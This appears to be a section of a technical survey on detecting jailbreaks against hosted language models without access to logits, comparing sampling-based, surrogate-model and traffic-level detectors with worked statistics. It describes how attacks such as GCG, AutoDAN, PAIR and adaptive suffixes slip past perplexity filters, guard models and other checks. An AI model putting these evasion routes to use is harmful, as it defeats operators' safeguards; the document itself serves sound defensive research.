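- **A neutral opening.** Researchers could replace "Sure, here is" with a phrase such as "On Tuesday, the". If the results stayed the same, agreement would have nothing to do with the signal.
- **Unfamiliar attacks.** Some jailbreaks should be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, since these are the cases in which a plain score is most likely to fail.

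Researchers should also compare a simple detector trained on both the jailbreak score and the KL divergence with one trained on the score alone. If the combined detector catches more new jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate, the divergence is useful, even if it detects jailbreaks poorly by itself. If not, the three extra classifier runs are unnecessary.

Neither OxideShield's documentation nor the FJD paper reports an experiment testing this substitution. Chen and colleagues compared FJD with perplexity, SmoothLLM and GradSafe (a detector that uses the target model's gradients), but not with a stand-alone safety classifier. 0DIN's comparison covers safety classifiers but includes neither FJD nor a KL method.

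The separate results do suggest that PAIR attacks would be useful for testing whether a classifier's scores differ from the model's output distribution. FJD's AUC against PAIR was between 0.90 and 0.996 on the four Llama 2 and Vicuna models that Chen and colleagues tested, while Prompt Guard 2 missed most of the PAIR attacks in 0DIN's test. The target model's output may therefore reveal some jailbreaks that a classifier misses. But the two tests used different prompts and thresholds, and SusFactor, also a stand-alone classifier, missed only 11.6% of the PAIR attacks.

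Two other comparisons come close to the missing experiment. One is MULI's result against Llama Guard, although only a quarter of the toxic prompts in that test were jailbreaks. In the other, Anthropic compared a stand-alone classifier with detectors that reuse the target model's internal values. The best of these detectors added only as much computation as one layer of the model, and it did slightly better than a stand-alone classifier that added about 25% more computation. Anthropic cautions that attackers who adapt to the detector could change that result.

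## Can repeated sampling recover the missing probabilities?

Repeated sampling can recover the probability of a common outcome, such as a refusal, but it works very poorly for the tiny probabilities that MULI uses. The operator sends the same prompt to a text-only API many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. The best-known detectors that work this way date from 2023 and 2024. They count refusals or compare whole answers and do not try to estimate token probabilities.

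### How many samples does an estimate need?

Suppose the true probability that an answer begins with "Sure" is p. Score each answer 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). If the n answers are independent, their variances add up, so the total has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the estimate and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

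SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.90, the standard error is 0.095 with ten samples and 0.03 with 100. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

Now suppose that benign prompts have a first-token confidence of 0.90 and jailbreaks 0.80, and that the operator accepts a 5% error rate each way. If the estimates roughly follow a normal curve, 5% of them fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value, and another 5% fall that far above it. The threshold therefore has to lie 1.645 standard errors below 0.90 and 1.645 above 0.80. Since √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, this requires

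0.10 = 1.645 × (0.3 + 0.4) / √n

The solution is n = 132.6, or 133 samples, with the threshold at about 0.857. One call to an API that returns log-probabilities would give the same probability without sampling error.

The operator can save some calls by checking after each answer whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. This sequential test needs about 60 to 72 samples on average for the same error rates.

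Smaller differences take many more samples to detect. Telling 0.90 from 0.89 takes about 10,000. Chen and colleagues compare a benign prompt with an AutoDAN jailbreak on Llama 2. The two prompts' confidence values differ by only about 0.000015 at a temperature of 1.25, so telling them apart would take about nine million samples.

With few samples, the estimate of first-token confidence is also too high on average, because the operator has to use the frequency of whichever token happened to come up most. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1, at least one of them will almost certainly appear at least twice in ten samples, giving an estimate of 0.2 or more. The error is largest for flat distributions, which are the ones FJD is meant to detect.

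Repeated sampling doesn't work for MULI because almost the whole vocabulary never appears in the samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a token at least once, an operator needs 299 samples if the token's probability is 0.01 and about 30,000 if it is 0.0001. A token that never appears has an estimated probability of zero and log-odds of minus infinity, which MULI's formula can't use.

### Counting refusals instead of tokens

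Sorting the answers into "refuses" and "complies" reduces the number of samples needed, because we have to estimate only one probability. Suppose a model has five ways to begin a refusal, each with a probability of 0.06. With 100 samples, the standard error for each opening is 0.024, or 40% of its probability. The standard error for all refusals together is 0.046, or 15% of their total probability of 0.30.

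The gap in refusal rates between jailbreaks and benign prompts may also be wider. If the model refuses a jailbreak in 30% of runs and a benign prompt in 0.5%, the operator could flag any prompt that gets at least one refusal in ten runs. This rule would miss 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of such jailbreaks and flag 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9% of such benign prompts.

Whether a reasoning model complies may be determined before its first visible token, so counting outcomes across repeated runs can reveal variation that log-probabilities from a single call do not. If a jailbreak works in 70% of runs, ten runs would include both successes and failures about 97% of the time.

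However, merging outcomes under one label hides any change within that label. A model that splits its probability between "Sure" and "The" as the first token complies either way, so a refusal count cannot replace FJD's first-token confidence. A refusal count also can't distinguish a jailbreak that works every time from an ordinary question, because the model refuses neither.

### Gradient Cuff

In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) try to catch jailbreaks that usually succeed. They found that a small change to the prompt tends to alter the refusal rate more for a jailbreak than for a benign prompt. Their detector first measures the refusal rate, then how much it changes when the prompt is slightly altered.

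In step 1, the target model answers the prompt N times. Yᵢ is 1 if answer i contains a phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot" and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated chance of a non-refusal, which they call the refusal loss, is

f(x) = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ

The detector rejects the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, meaning the model refused more than half the time. The phrase list is crude, since an apology letter the user asked for could count as a refusal.

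Step 2 changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. The detector draws P random vectors u₁, …, u_P and adds a small multiple of each, μuᵢ, to every token's embedding. It then measures the refusal loss again for each altered version and calculates

g(x) = Σᵢ [(f(e(x) ⊕ μuᵢ) − f(e(x))) / μ] uᵢ

where e(x) is the original set of embeddings and ⊕ means adding the same vector to every token. The result estimates the gradient, which shows how steeply the refusal loss changes around the prompt. For example, if no answer is a refusal before a change and three out of ten are afterwards, f falls from 1.0 to 0.7. With μ = 0.02, the term in square brackets is −15.

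The detector flags the prompt if the length of g(x) is above a threshold. Hu, Chen and Ho used benign prompts to set the threshold, so that the two steps together reject at most 5% of them. They used N = P = 10, which requires N × (P + 1) = 110 answers per prompt, or ten if step 1 rejects the prompt.

The evaluation used 100 benign prompts and six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, a related attack called TAP, translation into other languages, and Base64, which encodes the request as a string of letters and digits. The table shows the average share of attacks refused.

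| Target model | Version | Attacks refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | Step 1 only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| | Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna (7B) | Step 1 only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| | Both steps | 74.3% | 3.4% |

These rates include prompts that the detector let through and the model then refused. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks with no detector, so step 1 added only about six percentage points. In their evaluation framework, Wang and colleagues separate the detector's blocks from the model's refusals by also measuring the share of attacks that get past the guardrail itself.

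Most of the benefit on Vicuna comes from step 2, which requires access to the embeddings. The company that hosts the model could run this step, but an operator using an ordinary API could not. Even with that access, the method is vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. When PAIR received feedback from the detector, the refusal rate on Vicuna fell from 69% to 36%.

Some of the measured steepness may also be sampling noise. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and the changes to the embeddings have no effect. Two batches of ten answers would still typically differ by about 0.2 in their refusal rates, and dividing that difference by 0.02 gives 10. Vicuna's embeddings have 4,096 values per token, so the length of g(x) would be roughly 200, assuming that the software averages over the ten changes, as the reported lengths suggest. That is above the threshold of 131 used for Vicuna.

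Step 2 may therefore partly detect prompts that the model refuses some of the time, which an operator could find by counting refusals. Repeating step 2 without changing the embeddings would show how much of its signal comes from noise. If most of the signal remained, a lower refusal threshold in step 1 might work nearly as well and would need only text.

### JailGuard

JailGuard needs only the model's answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, start from the idea that jailbreaks are fragile, so small edits make some copies fail while others still work. The detector has five steps:

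1. Make eight altered copies of the prompt by adding punctuation, inserting the string "[Mask]" or translating the text into another language and back.
2. Collect the target model's answer to each copy.
3. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging standard word vectors, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of answers.
4. For each answer, divide its similarities to all eight answers by their total, so that they add up to one.
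5. Calculate the KL divergence between every pair of these rows, and flag the prompt if any value is at least 0.02.

The detector also flags the prompt if all eight answers are refusals, since they would be too similar to trigger step 5.

Suppose there are only three answers: A and B, which comply in the same words, and C, a refusal with a similarity of 0.4 to each of them. A's similarities to A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0.4, which normalize to 0.417, 0.417 and 0.167. C's are 0.4, 0.4 and 1, which normalize to 0.222, 0.222 and 0.556. The KL divergence from A to C is about 0.32, far above the threshold. If C were a reworded version of the same answer, with a similarity of 0.9, the divergence would be about 0.005.

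This calculation applies KL divergence to rows of rescaled similarities between finished answers, so it does not estimate the model's output distribution. Two answers that say the same thing but open with different words have almost no divergence, whereas a detector that reads first-token probabilities would register the difference. JailGuard's threshold of 0.02 therefore has no meaning for token probabilities.

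Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on GPT-3.5 with 6,000 benign prompts and 4,000 successful attacks, half of them jailbreaks and half prompt injections. JailGuard caught 86.1% of the attacks and flagged about 14% of the benign prompts. The best version of SmoothLLM caught 45% and flagged about 6%. These results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used 70% of the same data to choose the threshold and the mix of edits.

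Comparing answers preserves information that a refusal count loses. When a vote based on refusal phrases replaced JailGuard's measure of divergence between answers, and its edits stayed the same, the share of attacks caught fell to 41.8%. Much of the loss came from prompt injections, which can change what the model does without causing a refusal.

JailGuard can also flag harmless prompts whose answers vary. For example, it flags "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram" because the model suggests different names each time. One unusual pair of answers is enough to trigger an alarm, so more copies make false alarms more likely. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 32 form 496. In a smaller test, going from two copies to 32 raised the share of attacks caught from 66% to 100%, but overall accuracy usually peaked between six and 14 copies.

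### SmoothLLM

Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this type in *SmoothLLM* (2023). The method randomly changes some characters in several copies of the prompt, sends each copy to the model, and takes a majority vote on whether the model refused. It is based on randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier more robust by combining its predictions on randomly altered inputs.

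In 2025, Candogan and colleagues compared SPD with SmoothLLM, which they ran with ten copies of each prompt and 10% of the characters changed in each copy. The table shows the version of SmoothLLM that swaps characters for others.

| Target model | GCG caught | AutoDAN caught | AlpacaEval flagged (benign) | QNLI flagged (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 99.8% | 92.7% | 57.8% | 90.7% |
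| Vicuna (13B) | 99.7% | 32.3% | 12.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.0% | 62.7% | 6.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 16.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% | not tested | 0.8% | 0.6% |

On Llama 2, SmoothLLM flagged more than half of the everyday instructions and nine out of ten factual questions. On GPT-4o-mini, it flagged almost no prompts, whether they were harmless or attacks. It also took about 23 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, compared with 0.36 seconds for SPD.

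Hu, Chen and Ho found far fewer false alarms, 0.4% on Llama 2 and none on the smaller Vicuna, even though they changed 20% of the characters. They used 110 copies and different benign prompts, but it is unclear whether that explains such a large gap. An operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate on their own traffic.

SmoothLLM can also make answers worse, because the user receives a reply to an altered prompt. In the Gradient Cuff tests, Llama 2 with SmoothLLM scored 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores 25%. With a perplexity filter, which does not change the prompt, it scored 41%.

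Chen and colleagues also compared SmoothLLM with FJD, a detector that reads probabilities. SmoothLLM's AUC against AutoDAN ranged from 0.51 to 0.84 on six open models, and FJD did better on all six. The developers of competing methods ran both this comparison and SPD's. Neither comparison can show how much detection performance is lost through sampling alone, because SmoothLLM also changes the prompt.

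### Uncertainty about meaning

Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling answers to an unchanged prompt, grouping them by meaning, and taking the entropy of the groups, −Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ, where qⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect made-up answers. The entropy is 0.61 if seven out of ten answers comply in much the same way and three refuse, and zero if all ten mean the same thing.

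Semantic entropy can be higher or lower than token probabilities suggest. A model that is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Certainly" has a first-token entropy of 0.69 nats, but its semantic entropy is zero if the answers mean the same thing. A harmless request for group names could have high semantic entropy, a problem JailGuard shares. Semantic entropy could also be low for a reliable jailbreak, because the model complies every time.

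More recently, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SelfGrader* for reading probabilities where possible, because generated text loses information and adds randomness. Their detector asks a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 9, and reads the logits of the ten digits instead of the digit the model writes. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, the average grade is 4.4. A single sampled answer would be either 2 or 8, and even the average of 100 samples would have a standard error of about 0.3.

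Researchers could test this directly on an open model by calculating the exact first-token entropy and estimating semantic entropy from, say, ten answers to each prompt. Comparing how well each measure separates the same jailbreaks from the same benign prompts would show how much detection accuracy depends on having the probabilities.

### Running a suspect prompt many times

The cost of sampling depends on how much of each answer the operator needs. To estimate first-token confidence, the operator can limit each answer to one token, but sending a 600-token prompt 133 times still uses about 80,000 input tokens. JailGuard needs longer answers and used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens per prompt, which cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5 prices. With a reasoning model, the operator would also pay for the hidden reasoning in every run.

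Running the copies in parallel saves time but not computation. On Llama 2, Gradient Cuff's 110 answers took 11.2 times as long as one answer when the researchers processed them together. RA-LLM, a method similar to SmoothLLM, saves computation by stopping once the vote is clear. In SPD's comparison, RA-LLM needed about ten of its 20 possible runs on average and took about four seconds per prompt on Llama 2.

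Sampling settings also affect the result. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, "Sure" will come up about 80% of the time at a temperature of 0.6. At a temperature of zero, every answer should be nearly the same. Some models don't let developers change the temperature, and an operator who doesn't know the temperature can't convert the counts back to the original probabilities.

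Caching can ruin the estimate without producing an error message. If a server stores answers and returns the same one for a repeated prompt, 133 calls give only one sample. Prompt caching does not cause this problem because it stores only the model's processing of the input, and the model still generates each answer separately.

Repeated runs also give a jailbreak more chances to work. If it succeeds 10% of the time, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The operator has to keep those answers from users and may have to explain the repeated requests to the model's provider. If the model can send emails or run code, the operator also has to disable those tools during the test, or a successful attack could use them several times before the detector reaches a decision.

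## Can a second, open model supply the missing signal?

An open model can show that a prompt is suspicious, but not whether the hosted model will comply with it. An operator who runs an open model alongside the hosted one can read all of the open model's logits and hidden states without repeatedly sending a suspect prompt to the hosted model. The open model, called a surrogate model in this role, can measure how unusual a prompt is, grade how harmful it is, or compare it with known examples.

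### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model predicts badly. For a prompt with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average negative logarithm is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. That is the perplexity of a model choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step.

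GCG's suffixes are strings of unrelated fragments, so their perplexity is very high. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) found in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that a perplexity filter flagged every prompt with such a string and none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench. A bomb-making question in good English passes because the filter measures only how predictable the wording is.

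A long fluent prompt can hide a short garbled suffix from a filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt. Suppose the negative natural logarithm of token probability averages 3 over 100 ordinary tokens and 8 over 20 suffix tokens. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 2,981, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 46. A windowed filter calculates perplexity separately for short stretches of text, so the ordinary tokens are less able to mask the suffix. Jain and colleagues found that windows of ten tokens worked best on average.

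Attackers can adapt by searching for strings that are both effective and fluent. This made GCG less successful, but the strings it found with a perplexity weight of 0.1 almost always passed the basic filter. They passed the windowed filter less reliably. Shorter strings were also more effective, succeeding 52% of the time on average at 10 tokens, compared with 32% at 20 tokens.

Perplexity can miss fluent attacks. Chen and colleagues also tested it on jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Some of these set the model's training to follow instructions against its safety training, which they call competing objectives. Against these, perplexity had an AUC of about 0.53 on five of the six target models and 0.49 on the sixth, close to guessing. The AUC was near zero against Cipher, because its prompts are more predictable than benign ones.

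An operator could flag prompts with either very low or very high perplexity. This might catch Cipher and GCG, but it would probably miss most hand-written jailbreaks, and it could flag harmless standard forms.

Ordinary text can have high perplexity too. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples scored with GPT-2: "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. The typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause false alarms for the same reason. In its tests, perplexity worked extremely well for detecting an attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly for one that produces readable text.

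The choice of surrogate also affects the error rates. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a perplexity-based detector for a different task, recognising machine-written text. Replacing GPT-Neo with the older GPT-2 raised the false-positive rate by about six percentage points, and the detector tended to do worse on non-English text. A jailbreak filter could have a similar problem if its surrogate was trained mostly on English.

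### Asking a model for a grade

A surrogate can judge a prompt's meaning if the operator asks it to. SelfGrader, the 2026 detector that reads the logits of digits, does this in five steps:

1. Put the user's prompt into a grading prompt that lists types of harm, gives example questions with scores, and asks for a maliciousness grade from 0 to 9.
2. Run the guard model, which is the model doing the grading, and read the logits of the ten digits at the position where the grade would appear.
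3. Apply the softmax to those ten logits, keep the two most likely grades, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and calculate the average grade, s₊.
4. Repeat with a prompt that asks how benign the user's prompt is, which gives s₋.
5. Calculate ½s₊ + ½(9 − s₋), and block the prompt if the result is above 4.5.

Suppose a role-play jailbreak gets these grades:

| Question to the guard model | Likely grades | Average grade | Most likely grade |
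|---|---|---|---|
| How malicious is it? | 4 (55%), 9 (45%) | 6.25 | 4 |
| How benign is it? | 5 (60%), 0 (40%) | 3 | 5 |

The score is ½ × 6.25 + ½ × (9 − 3) = 6.125, so SelfGrader blocks the prompt. If the operator had only the printed grades, which are the most likely ones, the score would be ½ × 4 + ½ × (9 − 5) = 4, and the prompt would pass. Those grades leave out the substantial chance that the prompt is as dangerous as possible.

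Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader against six types of jailbreak, including 1,000 hand-written ones, requests in Bengali and attacks spread over several turns. In most tests, the target model graded its own prompts, so there was no second model. They also used two separate guard models trained by other researchers, SelfDefend and GuardReasoner. The table shows averages over the six attacks and over four sets of benign prompts.

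| Target model | Guard model | Number of grades | Attacks let through | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | Itself | 101 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| | Itself | 10 | 6.0% | not given |
| | SelfDefend | 10 | 18.3% | not given |
| | GuardReasoner | 10 | 18.1% | not given |
| Vicuna (13B) | Itself | 10 | 18.5% | 0.5% |
| | SelfDefend | 10 | 18.7% | 47.0% |
| | GuardReasoner | 10 | 12.0% | 5.3% |
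| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Itself | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | Itself | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The attack success rate on Llama 3 was 0.11% with SelfGrader and 10% without any defence, but the target model's own refusals help lower both figures.

The perfect results on the two Qwen models need replication. They cover more than 2,000 attacks and 2,000 benign prompts. Other researchers chose 1,000 of the benign prompts because they look harmful.

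The rows with a separate guard matter most to an operator whose hosted model returns only text, but their results are much less impressive. With SelfDefend as the guard, 12.3% of the hand-written jailbreaks got through when the target was Llama 3 and 0.9% when it was Vicuna. These figures should match, because both tests used the same 1,000 prompts and the guard acts before the target model runs. Llama Guard let through about 56% of these prompts whichever model was the target. Something else probably differed between the SelfDefend runs, but the discrepancy is unexplained.

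SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds per prompt with Llama 3 as its own guard, compared with 0.86 seconds for Llama 3 to answer without a guard. With a separate guard model, it took about 1.3 seconds and needed at least 14 gigabytes of extra memory. The other detectors' timings are harder to interpret, since Prompt Guard, a small classifier, took over ten seconds in the same comparison, and such classifiers usually take milliseconds.

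### How much do the digit logits add?

Zhang and colleagues do not compare the digit logits with the printed grade, so their results do not show how much detection improves when an operator can read the logits. They could find out by changing only one setting. SelfGrader normally keeps the most likely fifth of the grades in step 3. If it kept only the most likely grade, the average would equal the grade that the model prints at a temperature of zero.

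With ten of the 101 grades, the smallest number tried, 8.5% of the hand-written jailbreaks got through. With the default of 20, 1.3% got through, and with 40 or more, between 7.5% and 7.9% did. The default does far better than the settings on either side of it, and these are the same jailbreaks as in the main results, so the share let through on new prompts might be closer to 8%.

The number of grades on the scale also affects the results. On Llama 3, 11.1% of attacks got through with two grades, 6.0% with ten and 2.5% with 101. These figures don't directly measure how much information is lost when the model prints a grade, because asking for a grade out of 100 is a different question from asking for a 0 or a 1.

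The other parts of the method matter. Without the scored examples in the grading prompt, 70% of attacks got through. Without the benignness question, SelfGrader flagged 29% of benign prompts, including 77% of a set of coding tasks.

Discarding the less likely grades makes SelfGrader easier to use with a hosted model, an advantage FJD lacks. SelfGrader needs only the 20 most likely of its 101 grades, so an API that returns 20 log-probabilities would be enough if all 20 tokens were grades. Rescaling those 20 probabilities removes any effect of the missing ones, even at a temperature other than 1.

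An attacker can also target the guard model. Zhang and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make it answer "0", added the suffix to the hand-written jailbreaks, and found that none got through. But a 0 means safe on the maliciousness grade and dangerous on the benignness grade, so a suffix that lowers both has opposing effects. A stronger test would search for text that lowers the maliciousness grade and raises the benignness grade. TAP, which rewrites its prompts in response to feedback, got 20% of its attacks past the guard.

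### Comparing a prompt with known examples

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Small open models can compute embeddings quickly. A detector can use them to check whether a new prompt is closer to known harmful prompts or to known benign ones.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) describes a detector called JDPI that uses an open embedding model. Qiu and Li first trained the model on pairs of prompts, moving the embeddings of prompts with the same label closer together and those of prompts with different labels further apart. They then grouped the harmful prompts into four to 12 clusters, did the same with the benign prompts, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype.

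To score a new prompt, JDPI finds its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and to the nearest benign one, d_b. The score is

p = exp(−d_h / T) / (exp(−d_h / T) + exp(−d_b / T))

If d_h is 0.2, d_b is 0.5 and the temperature T is 0.1, the score is 0.953. At T = 1, it is 0.574. The formula resembles the softmax in a language model, but changing the temperature cannot change which of two prompts looks more suspicious, because the order depends only on d_b − d_h.

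Qiu and Li compared JDPI with a classifier that they trained on the same embeddings, and with Llama Guard 3.

| Dataset | JDPI accuracy | Classifier accuracy | JDPI AUC | Classifier AUC | Llama Guard 3 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 94.1% | 94.4% | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.678 |
| WildJailbreak | 95.2% | 95.5% | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.728 |
| BeaverTailsQA | 80.5% | 82.2% | 0.877 | 0.894 | 0.704 |

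JDPI almost matches the classifier on the first two datasets and uses at least 66% fewer labelled examples, because it needs no separate set to train a classifier. The comparison with Llama Guard is less fair because Qiu and Li adapted JDPI to each dataset but used Llama Guard as released.

JDPI did less well on a fourth dataset, TomGibbs, which contains requests disguised by swapping words. It missed 9.9% of the harmful prompts there, compared with 1.2% for the classifier, and both flagged about 11% of the benign ones. But when Qiu and Li replayed the same requests as conversations, adding one user message at a time, the classifier flagged every conversation, harmful or not. JDPI flagged 22% of the benign conversations and missed 4% of the harmful ones.

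Both detectors did much worse when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another from a different source. Averaged over the 12 such pairings, JDPI flagged 33% of benign prompts and missed 26% of harmful ones, while the classifier flagged 47% and missed 17%. JDPI's average accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher, but both made too many errors for most products, so an operator would need labelled examples from their own users.

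### Does the signal carry over to the target model?

An open surrogate model may be enough to block attempted jailbreaks, whether or not they would work. Predicting which attempts will succeed is much harder, because the same prompt can work on one model and fail on another.

The SelfGrader tests show how large this difference can be. Without a guard, 47.4% of the 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks succeeded on Vicuna, 25.7% on Qwen2.5, 7.8% on Llama 3 and none on Qwen3.5. If a surrogate correctly identified all 1,000 as jailbreaks, and each identification were treated as a prediction that the target would comply, 474 of the predictions would be right for Vicuna and none for Qwen3.5.

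A surrogate's grade can also change when the target model's behaviour does not. When Zhang and colleagues added grading-prompt examples that treated medical questions as forbidden, the share of MedQA medical exam questions that SelfGrader blocked rose from 0.4% to 94%. The examples changed the guard's policy, but not how likely the target model was to answer.

Chen and colleagues' results show a similar gap between perplexity and the target model's own output. The table gives the range of AUCs across their six target models. The first-token confidence results don't use FJD's added instruction.

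| Attack | Perplexity | First-token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, competing objectives | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.92 |
| Hand-written, other | 0.68 to 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| Cipher | 0.007 to 0.027 | 0.30 to 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.05 to 0.89 |

Perplexity hardly changes from one target model to the next, except against AutoDAN, which writes different prompts for each model. First-token confidence changes a great deal, so perplexity cannot be measuring whatever makes the target models respond so differently. Perplexity's consistency helps an operator who often changes models, but it also misses the same hand-written attacks on every model.

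Tests on GPT-3.5, a closed model, compared FJD with perplexity, the surrogate signal. Perplexity had AUCs of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.72, depending on which open model the attacks came from, while FJD stayed above 0.94 using GPT-3.5's own probabilities. Perplexity was useful but clearly weaker, even though some of the attacks came from GCG, which produces the kind of garbled text that perplexity detects best.

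An operator could also run FJD itself on an open model and assume that the hosted model's confidence follows the same pattern. This is risky because the ranges in the table show that AutoDAN lowers first-token confidence on Llama 2 but raises it on Vicuna. A low value can therefore indicate an attack on one model and a benign prompt on another.

An experiment on attacks designed to evade FJD supports the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues made these attacks directly on the smaller Vicuna, FJD's AUC on that model fell to 0.48. FJD on Vicuna still had an AUC of 0.90 for attacks made on Llama 2 and 0.89 for those made on Guanaco. Text that hides an attack from FJD on one model may therefore not hide it on another. This helps an operator who can read the target model's probabilities, but it is less reassuring for one who runs FJD on a surrogate, because an attacker who identifies the surrogate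 could adapt to it while still jailbreaking the target.

Researchers could measure transfer directly by treating one open model as the closed target and another as the surrogate. They would run each jailbreak on the target several times, record how often it succeeded, and check whether the surrogate's score separated the successful jailbreaks from the failed ones. They would have to exclude benign prompts, because otherwise the score could get a high AUC just by separating jailbreaks from benign prompts, even if it did not predict which jailbreaks would work.

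## Can a classifier's outputs reveal a shift across many prompts?

A classifier's outputs can reveal a change in traffic if the classifier scores the new prompts differently from the old ones. The operator compares two large sets of outputs and does not need the target model's logits. The comparison does not identify individual attacks, and detecting attacks that make up a small share of traffic can take thousands of prompts. It cannot detect a new jailbreak that gets the same scores as ordinary prompts, however many prompts the operator collects.

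### Comparing this week's prompts with a reference set

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. Here, one set is the classifier's outputs for benign prompts, and the other is its outputs for this week's traffic.

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of benign prompts and 60% of attacks. If attacks make up 1% of this week's traffic, the overall flag rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% = 2.58%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal week. The number of prompts required is

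n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the normal flag rate and p₁ is the new one. The constants come from the normal curve, 1.645 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.0258, the answer is about 3,900 prompts. The table shows how this number changes with the share of attacks and the classifier's ability to recognise them.

| Attacks as a share of traffic | Attacks flagged | Overall flag rate | Prompts needed |
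|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2.58% | 3,900 |
| 1% | 20% | 2.18% | 38,500 |
| 1% | 5% | 2.03% | 1.4 million |
| 0.1% | 60% | 2.058% | 364,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the classifier flags attacks and benign prompts at the same rate, so the overall flag rate stays at 2% no matter what share of the traffic is attacks.

These figures apply only if the operator knows the normal flag rate exactly. An operator who estimates it from a reference set of the same size needs about 8,200 prompts in each set. The formula also treats prompts as independent. If users send prompts in groups of ten near-copies that all get the same label, 3,900 prompts provide only as much information as 390 independent ones.

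Harmless prompts can also raise the flag rate. If a locksmiths' association starts using the chatbot, its members' questions could raise the flag rate for benign prompts from 2% to 2.58%, and the test would give the same result as if attacks had caused the rise.

### When does a change in outputs mean more attacks?

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows when a classifier's outputs reveal a change in the mix of classes. One example is a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. It predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients after its training in August, and for 5% in January. Since the model is the same, the X-rays must have changed.

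To conclude that the share of pneumonia cases has changed, they need three conditions:

- **Each class looks the same as before.** The share of attacks can change, but attacks must resemble earlier attacks and benign prompts must resemble earlier benign prompts. Lipton and colleagues call this label shift.
- **The reference data include every class that appears in the new data.**
- **The classifier's confusion matrix is invertible.** This matrix shows how often the classifier gives each label to each class.

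For the classifier in the example, the confusion matrix is

| | Benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Flagged | 0.02 | 0.60 |

A two-by-two matrix is invertible if its determinant is not zero. Here the determinant is 0.98 × 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.58, which is also the gap between the two flag rates, 0.60 and 0.02. If the classifier flagged only 2% of attacks, the determinant would be zero. The classifier does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, but fewer prompts are needed when the gap between the flag rates is wider.

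When all three conditions hold, the distribution of outputs changes if and only if the share of attacks changes. The operator can also estimate that share by subtracting 0.02 from the flag rate and dividing by 0.58. For example, a flag rate of 2.58% gives an estimate of 1%. With 3,900 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.9%, so a sample of this size is large enough to detect the attacks but doesn't give a precise estimate of their share.

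Jailbreaks often violate the first condition because attackers invent new exploits. Suppose a new type of attack makes up 3% of traffic and the classifier flags only 20% of it. The flag rate is then 2.54%, and the formula gives a share of 0.9%, less than a third of the true figure.

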